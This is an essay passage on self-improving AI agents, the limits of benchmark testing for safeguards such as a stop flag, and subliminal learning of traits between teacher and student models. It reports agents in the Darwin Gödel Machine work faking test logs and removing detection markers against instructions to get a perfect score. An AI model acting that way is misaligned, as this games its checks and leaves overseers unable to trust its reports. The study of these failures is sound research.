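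Later systems make more of the agent editable. In *Hyperagents* (2026), agents can also edit how they propose and apply improvements, and they can work on tasks other than coding. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) groups this system with the Gödel Agent of 2025, which can also edit its own procedure for self-modification. As agents become able to edit these procedures, a fixed top level covers less of what matters.

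Another descendant, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, judges an agent by the whole line of agents that come from it, as the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem that, under reasonable assumptions, exact knowledge of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. The measure is closer to tiling theory because it depends on what an agent will go on to build. But it is still based on test scores, so a property that never affects the scores has no effect on the measure.

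### What the tests leave out

Suppose that A0 solves all of 200 tasks drawn at random from a large collection. If it would fail on 1.5 per cent of the collection, it had less than a 5 per cent chance of solving all 200, so its failure rate is probably lower than 1.5 per cent. This is useful evidence about that collection of tasks. But if the operator never sets the flag in any of them, a version of A0 with the flag check and a version without it get the same score, and a million more tasks of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them.

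A property that the tests ignore can also be lost gradually by accident. If each rewrite has a 2 per cent chance of breaking the flag check, only about 36 per cent of lineages still have a working check after 50 generations. If the check takes a little time and the tests have a time limit, selection may even favour agents that have lost it. Zhang and colleagues warn that self-improvement could amplify misalignment over the generations if the benchmarks miss properties such as safety. They found no sign of malicious behaviour in their own agents.

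The obvious remedy is to set the flag in some of the tests. This should catch accidents and open disobedience, but *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's account of its own system, describes an experiment that shows how it can fail. Some agents had faked logs to make it look as if they had tested their code. The agents later took these logs at face value and concluded that their changes worked. The researchers then added special markers that let a scoring program detect invented results, and told the system to raise its score for honest tool use. It often found real solutions, but in some cases it removed the markers against explicit instructions, and one agent that did so got a perfect score.

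The researchers noticed because the archive recorded every change. An agent that can edit the evidence behind its score can do well on a test of a safeguard without having the safeguard, much as A0 could satisfy the flag rule by cutting the wire. Testing a recursive property is even harder, because finding out whether an agent builds corrigible successors requires letting it build some and then watching what those successors build.

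### Traits that pass without being chosen

A trained system can also pass on properties that nobody selected. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their set-up. For example, the researchers tell a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and then have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They train a "student" model on the numbers, which contain no reference to cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may then say that it loves cats.

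Cloud and colleagues explained this by the starting weights that teacher and student share. A simplified version of the argument takes three steps.

1. Let the student have weights θ and the teacher θ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where J is a matrix that records how much each output moves when each weight moves.
2. Training the student to copy the teacher's output, with squared error as the measure of failure, changes its weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number.
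3. The overlap between this change and Δ is η|JΔ|², which is never negative.

So the student never moves away from the teacher, and usually moves somewhat towards it, whatever the input was about. The argument does not apply if the two models start from different weights. Cloud and colleagues found little transfer through numbers between models with different base models, which suggested that a shared base model might be necessary.

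Later work has made this less clear-cut. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of a liking for cats, dogs or tigers between the OLMo and Qwen models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found some transfer of a liking for cats from Qwen to Llama, another family of models. In its experiments, a Qwen student and a Llama student trained on the same million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model. The Qwen student then named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers. The Llama student did so in a few per cent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

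*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) gives the most systematic comparison. It uses small models whose makers had varied the starting weights and the order of the training data separately. The table shows how often a student came to favour the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and how much its probability of naming that animal typically rose in those runs.

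| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

All of these rates are well above chance, so a shared base isn't necessary, but it makes the effect much stronger. Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained all of a model's weights, which counts against the idea that it comes only from LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on instead.

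A model can pass on abilities in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a model given extra training in counting letters answered 11,000 everyday requests. A copy of its base model, trained on those answers, improved at counting letters by 16.8 percentage points. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, barely improved, scoring 9.5 per cent against 9.3 for its control.

Of these experiments, the one in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) comes closest to testing a safety property. The paper studies how misaligned behaviour passes from teacher to student through harmless-looking data, and finds that the teacher determines the direction of the change and the data determines its size. If a developer uses one well-behaved model to write training data for the next, the successor might inherit some of its good conduct without the developer intending it, but might also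 inherit a fault that no filter on the data would find. The successor would probably inherit less of either if it had a new base model, which a much more capable successor may well have.

Measuring the teacher isn't enough to predict what it will pass on. Tang and colleagues used made-up documents to give some teachers their preference. When they wrote the statements of preference in the first person, the teacher's preference grew stronger but less of it reached the student. A developer who had carefully measured a model's corrigibility would therefore still have to measure the corrigibility of its student.

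The experimenters, not the teachers, picked the student, the data and the training method. The results therefore show what students inherit, but not what teachers would choose to pass on, which is the subject of tiling theory. A trait might pass to a copy very reliably even though the teacher would leave it out if it could design its own successor. A model could also try to pass on its safeguards and fail because its student is built on a different base model.

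An experiment on preference would have to give the model a choice. Researchers could ask a model that obeys a stop signal to train its own replacement, and let it choose between training data that teaches the same obedience and cheaper data that doesn't. They would then test the replacement and ask it to train the next model under the same conditions, continuing for several generations. If each model chose the more expensive data, that would be some evidence that obedience tiles, at least at the prices and in the situations tested.
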